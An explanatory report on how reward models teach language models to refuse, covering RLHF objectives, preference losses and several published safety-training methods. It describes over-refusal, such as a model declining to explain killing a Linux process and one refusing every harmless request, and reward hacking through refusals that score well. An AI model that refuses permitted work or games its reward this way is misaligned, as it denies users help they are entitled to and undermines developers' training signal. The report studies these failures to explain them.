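# Reward models for refusals, and what happens when a language model is optimised hard against them

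## What is a reward model, and how does it shape the way a language model refuses?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to represent how good the response is. Developers use these scores late in training to move a large language model that already writes fluently towards the kinds of answers they want, including refusals. People ask public chatbots for bomb recipes and strangers' home addresses, so a developer has to decide when the language model should refuse, how it should word the refusal and how much help it should offer instead. Training with a reward model is one of the main ways to build those decisions into the language model's behaviour.

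In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, the language model is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Each answer a user sees is sampled from those probabilities, so the same model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

### From text predictor to policy

After its first stage of training, a language model does little more than predict the next word of web text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this example to show why a second stage, supervised fine-tuning, is necessary. In this stage the model still learns to predict the next word, but it trains on good answers to prompts. If those answers include refusals, the model learns to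 refuse.

Imitation shows the model what to write but never what to avoid, and somebody has to write the ideal answer first. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey from a statistical perspective, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this by using people's comparisons for training.

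The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models. The team first used supervised fine-tuning to train a language model on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted. It then had 40 contractors rank several of the model's outputs for each prompt in another dataset of 33,000, and trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, in which the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The recipe spread because human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

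In that last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, and no one reads them as the language model generates them. Any errors in the reward model's predictions of the contractors' preferences therefore become part of the training signal.

### One request through the loop

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks for the electrical specifications of a circuit that will set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Both a fireworks crew and somebody building a bomb need such figures. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, with calculations and a parts list. When the researchers asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, o3 wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained by a different method, declined to give the figures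 but pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit model without numbers.

In a simplified training step, the policy writes three responses to this request: the full answer, the flat refusal and the partial answer. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The average is 1, so the algorithm raises the probability of the words in the partial answer, lowers the probability of the words in the full answer, and doesn't push the refusal in either direction. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so this update also shifts its replies to similar requests.

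Algorithms differ in the standard they use for a good score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict the score and compares the actual score with that prediction. It also clips its updates, so that a batch of samples stops pushing a word's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use the extra network. It draws a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group, much as in the example above.

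Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy writes the partial answer 20% of the time, the chance that at least one partial answer appears is 59% in four draws and 97% in sixteen. Whenever one appears, it gets the highest score from the reward model in the example and is kept. A developer can therefore apply considerable pressure towards high scores without changing the policy's parameters.

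### The objective, and what holds the policy back

Most RLHF training maximises the following quantity, where x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the policy as it stood when this stage began:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses that the policy writes. Left alone, it would drive the policy towards whichever response scores highest, however strange. The second term subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point:

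KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

The average is taken over responses sampled from the trained policy, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows fastest when the trained policy often writes things that the starting policy almost never wrote. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its start to raise its score.

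For a fixed reward model the best possible policy has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues set out: multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With invented starting probabilities, and treating each kind of reply as a single response, the fireworks request comes out like this:

| Response | Starting probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
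|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 50% | 1 | 43% | 4% |
| Partial answer | 20% | 2 | 47% | 96% |
| Full answer | 30% | 0 | 10% | 0.05% |

The divergence is 0.23 nats at the higher β and 1.39 at the lower. Swapping the reward model's top two scores, so that the refusal gets 2 and the partial answer 1, makes the policy refuse 99% of the time at β = 0.25, where it had nearly always given partial help.

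The KL penalty is also smaller for shifts towards responses that the starting policy already favours. If a policy starts by refusing 50% of the time, the penalty for moving to refusing every time is only 0.69 nats, compared with 1.61 nats for always giving the partial answer. The penalty therefore does little to stop a policy that already refuses often from refusing every time.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that the penalty also limits the behaviour the policy can explore, including better behaviour. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models have switched the penalty off.

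### Kinds of refusal

The three replies above are points on a longer scale, and researchers do not cut the scale in the same places.

A hard refusal states plainly that the model will not help and says little else, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A soft refusal also declines, but fits the reply to the person. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reserves soft refusals for conversations about self-harm and calls for an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state, something like "I'm so sorry you're hurting. I can't help with this, but you deserve support." *SafeSwitch* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any refusal that includes an explanation and constructive suggestions.

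Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out the details that could do harm. For example, a model asked how car thieves work gives a broad overview of commonly known methods but no procedure. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines partial compliance more narrowly, as a vague or incomplete answer with no explicit statement of refusal. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks circuit opened with "Sorry", so under that definition it counts as redirection, the paper's term for declining and offering something related. This report uses "partial compliance" for both.

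Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. In the best-known case, a user asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model how to kill a Linux process, the ordinary phrase for stopping a program. The model declined to explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being."

These boundaries affect what a study counts as a refusal. Zheng and colleagues class partial compliance as a form of refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) similarly counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. Mu and colleagues' grader, by contrast, marks a response as complying if it answers at least some part of the request. The same cautious overview could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and the compliance rate in another, so comparing percentages across papers requires checking their definitions first.

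### The reward as an alignment template

Ranking these kinds of reply for a given request describes the response one wants. That description is the alignment template, the pattern of a good response that a reward encodes and the policy is fitted to. Sometimes people write the template out. Mu and colleagues illustrate theirs with a scoring rule for requests that the model should flatly refuse. A short apology with a statement of inability earns 7, the top mark. Each fault, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and any disallowed content lowers it to 1, the minimum.

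Yuan and colleagues use a different template in safe-completion, OpenAI's training method that rewards the most helpful response within the safety policy. They score safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 1, and multiply the two scores. A dangerous full answer scores 0 however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it is safe but not very helpful. A partial answer that stays within the policy can beat both. For the fireworks request, the short apology wins under Mu and colleagues' rule for flat refusals, but the partial answer can win when the scores are multiplied. This is the same swap as in the worked example, and here it happens because the two groups wrote different definitions of a good reply.

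More often nobody writes the template down. A reward model trained on comparisons learns it from whatever the preferred responses had in common, which may not be what the designers had in mind. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. The designers wanted replies to offer appropriate support, but a US number is of no use to a user in another region. A reward model trained on such rankings can score replies with the number highly wherever the user lives, and the policy will then learn to supply it, because training reinforces whatever scores highly, whether or not the designers intended it.

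A template is a pattern that the reward favours, and it can leave the wording open. Many different sentences satisfy "short apology, statement of inability, no lecture", for example. Boilerplate is fixed wording that the policy repeats across prompts whether or not it fits, such as "As an AI language model". A template can lead to boilerplate because a policy that has found one sentence with a reliably high score gains nothing from varying it unless the reward favours variety or fit. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" matches the template when the request is for a bomb recipe, but it is boilerplate as an answer to the Linux question.

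### Proxy, gold and over-optimisation

The reward model's score is therefore a substitute for a better measure of quality. Researchers call the score that the policy trains on the proxy reward, and the better measure, which they use to check the policy, the gold reward. Ideally, careful human judges would supply the gold reward, but they are too slow and expensive to consult throughout a training run. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, describes the usual workaround, which is to use a large reward model in place of the human judges, train smaller reward models on its outputs, and score the policy with both.

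Over-optimisation is training against a proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops improving or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen, but the proxy is an imperfect measure. Lambert lists over-refusal and stock phrases among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

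Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that the reward's designers would reject. Many papers, including Miao and colleagues', treat it as a synonym for over-optimisation. Keeping the terms separate is useful because over-optimisation describes how two measurements change during training, while reward hacking describes what the policy does. For example, a policy is hacking its reward if it starts declining ordinary chemistry homework because refusals score well on anything that mentions chemicals. Reading its answers is enough to show this, without plotting the measurements.

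A reward model that predicts people's choices well on average can still fail when a policy trains against it. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, any learned score contains errors, and a search for the highest score tends to find responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Second, the policy changes as it trains and begins to write responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons the reward model learned from. The reward model may score these responses inaccurately even if it was accurate on the earlier ones.

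For refusals, even the gold reward has to represent a particular group's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. The person who asked about the firing circuit would probably rate the full answer highest, but the company's safety staff would not. A policy can therefore look over-optimised by one group's standard while it is still improving by the other's.

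## How is a reward model trained to rank refusals against answers?

The scores of 0, 1 and 2 in the fireworks example were invented. A real reward model learns its scores from people's comparisons of responses, because direct ratings are unreliable. One annotator might give a response 6 out of 10 when another would give it 8.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each response a hidden strength, exp(r), where r is the response's score. The chance that response a beats response b is a's share of the combined strength:

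P(a beats b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(r_a). Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its comparisons. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

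loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. The size of the gradient that widens this gap is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct ranking, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

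The size of the gap between the two scores also depends on how many annotators agree. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer a refusal to an answer, the average loss is lowest when the refusal scores about 1 point higher. If all 100 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap widens until training ends or the network reaches its limits.

Developers usually build the scorer by taking a pretrained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and adding one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, as Liu, Shi and Sun show, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the language model extracts from the prompt and response, and training becomes logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. A feature that both responses share cancels out, so training depends only on the features that differ. If the winning refusals in the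 data all open with an apology and the losing answers never do, the comparisons can't show whether the annotators liked the apology or the withholding of information.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt because both responses always answer the same prompt. A refusal that scores −2 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily worse than a refusal that scores 3 on another. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the added amount either, since it multiplies every response's exp(r/β) by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. The lack of a fixed zero point becomes a problem when a developer wants to know whether a response is safe enough, because one of two dangerous replies is still ranked above the other.

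### Two correct labels for one pair

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator would be right to pick the first response if asked which is more helpful, and the second if asked which is less harmful.

If one dataset contains equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the reward model learns to give the murder guide and the refusal the same score, because that minimises the average loss. With three harmlessness labels for every helpfulness label, it learns to score the refusal 1.1 higher. The strength of the preference therefore depends on how many labels of each kind the developer happened to collect.

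Asking annotators for one overall judgement leaves them to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves. When Dai and colleagues did this, their crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when workers judged the two separately. Separate questions help, but much disagreement remains, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree about half the time.

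### Anthropic's mixed comparisons

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for help with text-based jobs and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply.

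The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the second, the team mostly used best-of-16 sampling to produce better replies, and it added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness ones. The third came from RLHF models that the team updated about once a week. It added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no harmlessness ones, so nearly all the data on harmful requests came from the earliest and weakest model.

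Anthropic trained one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the proportions of the data set the balance between the two. To see how much the proportions mattered, the team held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of each kind in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This means that a reward model trained only on helpfulness will usually score the harmful reply higher when someone asks for harm.

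Mixed training mostly solved this. The team suggests that a reward model trained this way may in effect classify the request first and then apply the matching standard. Larger models did this more reliably. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters), but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

Having workers pick the more harmful reply caused a subtler problem. Each conversation continued from the reply they picked, so after the first turn the data held few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Bai, Jones and colleagues wanted a model that would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Their data showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead. The policy could probably get a very good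 score just by recognising a harmful request and giving a reply such as "I can't answer that". The researchers advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply.

Anthropic's comparisons became a public dataset, HH-RLHF, that many later projects reused, sometimes without regard to what the labels meant. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) quotes a pair in which the rejected response declines to give out Senator Warren's home address and the preferred one is "Sure, what's your question?" The annotator had marked the refusal as less helpful, but a developer who reads "rejected" as "unsafe" would train a model to comply. The same project used GPT-4o-mini to filter HH-RLHF and a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. The 88% it removed aren't all errors, because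 a pair of two safe replies can still teach a reward model which refusal people prefer.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, cleaned HH-RLHF less severely. They had GPT-4 judge every pair four times, kept those where at least three judgements agreed, and removed ties, empty or duplicate responses, and pairs whose preferred response was toxic. On the cleaned harmlessness test, a GPT-J reward model of a kind common in earlier research chose correctly 45% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 66% on helpfulness. GPT-4's judgements determined the correct answers, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4's preferences about refusals.

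### Llama 2's two reward models and its threshold

Meta avoided the mixture by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the models, counts 1,418,091 comparisons of its own across the two. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used the rating to add a margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss:

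loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For example, when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so the model has to separate the scores further. Clearer preferences got larger margins.

For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Most of the safety comparisons therefore taught the reward model finer distinctions between two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

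On Meta's safety test, the separately trained safety model chose correctly only slightly more often than the helpfulness model (64.5% against 62.8%), probably because Meta had mixed some safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data. The gap was wider on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Both models did far better when annotators had called one response significantly better, with the safety model choosing correctly on 94.3% of such safety pairs.

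During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the scores with a switch:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score was the reward.
- Otherwise the helpfulness score was the reward.

This rule needs an absolute score, which comparisons alone don't determine, so Meta checked the threshold against labelled responses in its safety test set. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but 45% of all the unsafe responses scored above it. If the prompt was untagged, an unsafe response above the threshold would be rewarded for being helpful. On tagged prompts, the rule ignored helpfulness, so if a hard refusal and a careful partial answer were both safe, only the safety model's scores determined which ranked higher.

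Meta also wrote alignment templates out in full and used the safety score to decide where to apply them. Annotators had sorted the adversarial prompts into risk categories, and Meta had an answer template for each. The one for misinformation told the model to refute the false claim, add evidence with sources, and point the user to further reading. The procedure was as follows:

1. Meta put the template in front of an adversarial prompt, as an instruction, and had the model answer.
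2. The safety reward model scored this answer and the one that the model gave without the template.
3. If the templated answer scored higher, Meta kept it and trained the model to produce it from the prompt alone.

The third step is called context distillation because the model learns to behave as if the instruction were still there. Templates written for a risk category raised safety scores more than a general instruction to be safe and responsible. The check in the second step was necessary because the instruction could make a good answer worse, and some replies became vague and raised only generic concerns.

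The check can be no more reliable than the safety model behind it. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was fake. The templated reply declines and recommends fact-checking and credible sources. It leaves out most of what the template asked for, because it neither refutes a claim nor cites any evidence. A reward model trained on people's comparisons may well still score the reply highly for matching the template's tone.

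Adding safety data made the model refuse harmless requests more often. It still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Dai and colleagues gave safety a natural zero. Their crowdworkers first marked each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers. Its loss has a Bradley–Terry term for each pair and an extra term for each response:

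−log σ(s · C), where C is the response's cost and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one

The extra term in effect compares each response with an imaginary one that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. It pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below, so the costs show whether a response is safe as well as which of two is worse.

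The policy then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost that changes during training. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and when it is under, λ falls. Some invented numbers show why a moving weight matters for refusals:

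| Response | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Partial answer | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Full answer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

The dangerous full answer scores highest at λ = 0, and the partial answer does at λ = 1. At λ = 3 the hard refusal scores highest, even though the partial answer is already safe, because the total still rises as the harm score falls further below zero. A developer who fixes λ too high will train the policy to refuse when it could have helped. Safe RLHF would lower λ again once the policy was safe on average.

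Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses on the team's evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, so the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything. The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 rated even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, worse than the weight that changed during training.

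Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average. In the table above, a policy that gives the full answer half the time and the hard refusal the other half has an average cost of zero, so it meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are dangerous. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the average. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

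### Labels from a feedback model

All of these systems depended on people to judge harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept 135,296 human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to produce all 182,831 harmlessness labels.

The policy writes two responses to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. A second language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, a written principle and the two responses as options A and B. One such principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The team takes the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter as the next word and rescales the two to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, for instance, the label is 70% for A and 30% for B. Training then proceeds as it does with human comparisons.

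A label of this kind is a soft label, while a plain statement that A won is a hard label. For a soft label q, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −q · log P(A beats B) − (1 − q) · log P(B beats A)

and is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(q / (1 − q)). A 70% label therefore asks for a gap of 0.85. A hard label asks for a gap without limit, whether the pair sets a bomb recipe against a refusal or one polite refusal against another. Soft labels keep the close calls close.

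Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. The benefit shrank when the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, because its reasoning usually settled on one option and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The team then restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Without the cap, the policy learned more extreme responses.

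The team also wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This made the reward model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout, probably because any single wording has quirks. If every label depended on a principle that happened to favour the sternest reply, the reward model would learn to favour sternness too. With 16 principles, a reply has to do well under most of them to win consistently. The evidence for both choices is thin because the team reports only impressions from reading the models' output, not measurements. The principles also didn't prevent boilerplate when training went on too long.

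The new labels also addressed evasive replies such as "I can't answer that." In the earlier project, workers had judged only harm, and an evasive reply is harmless, so their labels had probably rewarded evasion. The policy trained on AI labels was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. The labels may not be the only cause, because before reinforcement learning the team had already trained the policy on responses that a model had criticised and rewritten, and those were rarely evasive.

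### Open recipes since 2025

Since then, the data has changed far more than the loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. Anthropic's 2022 collection had about 160,000. They trained eight reward models on the comparisons they kept, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. Variants of that earlier model with modified losses had not improved on its average, which supports the team's view that the data was what limited performance.

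Labelling on this scale requires both people and language models. Annotators first checked a small set of comparisons carefully, using search engines and other tools, to produce "gold" labels. The team then had language models label further comparisons, showing them similar gold examples for each, and combined the votes of several models into "silver" labels. They trained the reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, they added up to eight similar pairs to the next round of labelling. They added fewer for each pair it got right with low confidence. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

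For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team used reward models to filter the data without further human help. They accepted a pair without further checks if the best reward model confidently agreed with its existing label. This method can't catch a labelling error that the reward model also makes. If the model and a public dataset both rate hard refusals too highly, the pairs that favour those refusals will look the most reliable.

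NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety comparisons in which, for harmful prompts, a safe reply beats an unsafe one and, for harmless prompts, a safe answer beats an over-refusal written from a template. Five models generate the responses and a classifier filters them. The harmless prompts fill a gap in older harmlessness data, which concentrated on requests where a refusal was a good reply. When refusals also lose some comparisons, the reward model has to take the request into account to score them. But because the losing refusals come from templates, it may learn to penalise their wording and miss over-refusals phrased differently.

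With automatic labels, the choice of labeller also determines which prompts the reward signal covers. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares a labeller that follows explicit rules with a language model acting as judge. The rules produced a clear preference on 799 prompts and the judge on 815, but only 621 prompts were in both sets.

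## How is a written refusal policy turned into a reward?

Annotators who compare responses for safety usually work from written instructions, but the reward model learns only from their choices. A rule that the comparisons don't illustrate therefore has no effect on the reward model's scores. Mu and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI, where the first language model they trained with human safety labels refused every harmless request in their evaluation set.

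Their annotators had rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7, with instructions to make the four as varied as possible. The instructions didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should include a badly rated refusal, and only about a third did, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as refusals marked as bad. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The team repaired the data by giving every harmless prompt a refusal from a list of about 50 and marking it as the worse response.

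OpenAI has published three methods that bring the text of its safety policy closer to the reward: Rule-Based Rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completions.

### Turning clauses into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues described Rule-Based Rewards in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had already been using them since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

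The method starts from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of reply to each category. In the simplified version the team used for its experiments, a request for malware calls for a hard refusal, and a message from somebody who wants to end their life calls for a soft one. If a user asks the model to classify a hateful text, the model should comply, because it doesn't have to write anything hateful.

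The researchers then broke the description of each type of reply into propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. "The response contains a short apology" is one. There are 21 in all, and the ideal replies look like this:

| Type of reply | What the ideal reply contains | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A short apology and a statement of inability to comply | Any further content, judgemental or insulting language, mention of a policy or law |
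| Soft refusal | An apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state, and gentle encouragement to seek professional help | Judgemental language, links or phone numbers, specific solutions, urgent commands |
| Compliance | A complete and accurate answer | Disallowed content, mention of a safety policy, claims to have human feelings |

The entry about phone numbers corrects for the annotators who had favoured replies with a US suicide hotline. Correcting their preference in human comparison data would have meant relabelling the data or collecting more. With Rule-Based Rewards, the team could write a proposition about whether the reply provided resources, and lower a soft refusal's score if it did. In one of the paper's samples, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a question about suicide with the US number. The model trained with the rules expresses sympathy and suggests a mental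 health professional, but gives no number.

A second language model, the grader, checks the propositions one at a time. It receives the conversation, a description of the relevant rules and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. Mu and colleagues split the task up this way because they had found language models more accurate on narrow questions than on rating a response against a whole policy.

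The researchers chose a model trained only to be helpful as the grader because it was more precise at recognising disallowed content. They labelled 518 responses and adjusted the wording of the grader's questions by hand so that its answers would match their labels. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, matched the labels 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

### Weighting the answers

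The grader's answers still have to become a single number. Mu and colleagues multiplied each one by a weight and added the results to the score of an ordinary reward model:

total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved an unsafe request. Each φ is a probability from the grader and each w is its weight. The formula has 20 such terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. In each case, five of the terms use the probability that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The team computed these five probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions.

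To fit the weights, the team needed responses with a known ranking, and the propositions made these easy to produce. For a prompt that the model should refuse, the researchers had a helpful-only model write one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (one might scold the user, for example) and one response with the disallowed content. The behaviour policy determines the order, so nobody had to rank them. For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the fit minimises

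loss = max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

which reaches zero once a leads by at least 1 point. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one gives no further reward for a wider gap.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts of the reward combine. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the grader is certain of all its own answers. The weights are +0.5 for an apology, +1 for a statement of inability, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3 for disallowed content.

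| Response | Helpful-only score | Score from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.2 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.3 |
| The instructions | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The helpful-only score alone would rank the instructions first. Adding the rules puts all three responses in the right order. The short refusal scores 1.8 above the scolding one, which is more than the required gap of 1, so that pair contributes no loss. The scolding refusal scores only 0.7 above the instructions, so that pair contributes a loss of 0.3, and the fit will keep adjusting the weights until the gap reaches 1.

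There are so few weights to learn that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The size of the weights matters because the rules compete with the helpfulness score. The team also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, and tested an "overoptimized" version with all of these multiplied by ten. The hand-set weights sometimes made the policy safer than the fitted weights did, but they generally made it refuse more harmless requests.

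### Safety gained and over-refusals avoided

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of the largest size. One had trained only on helpfulness data, one had also trained on the repaired human safety labels, and one used Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers from the team judged the replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
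|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

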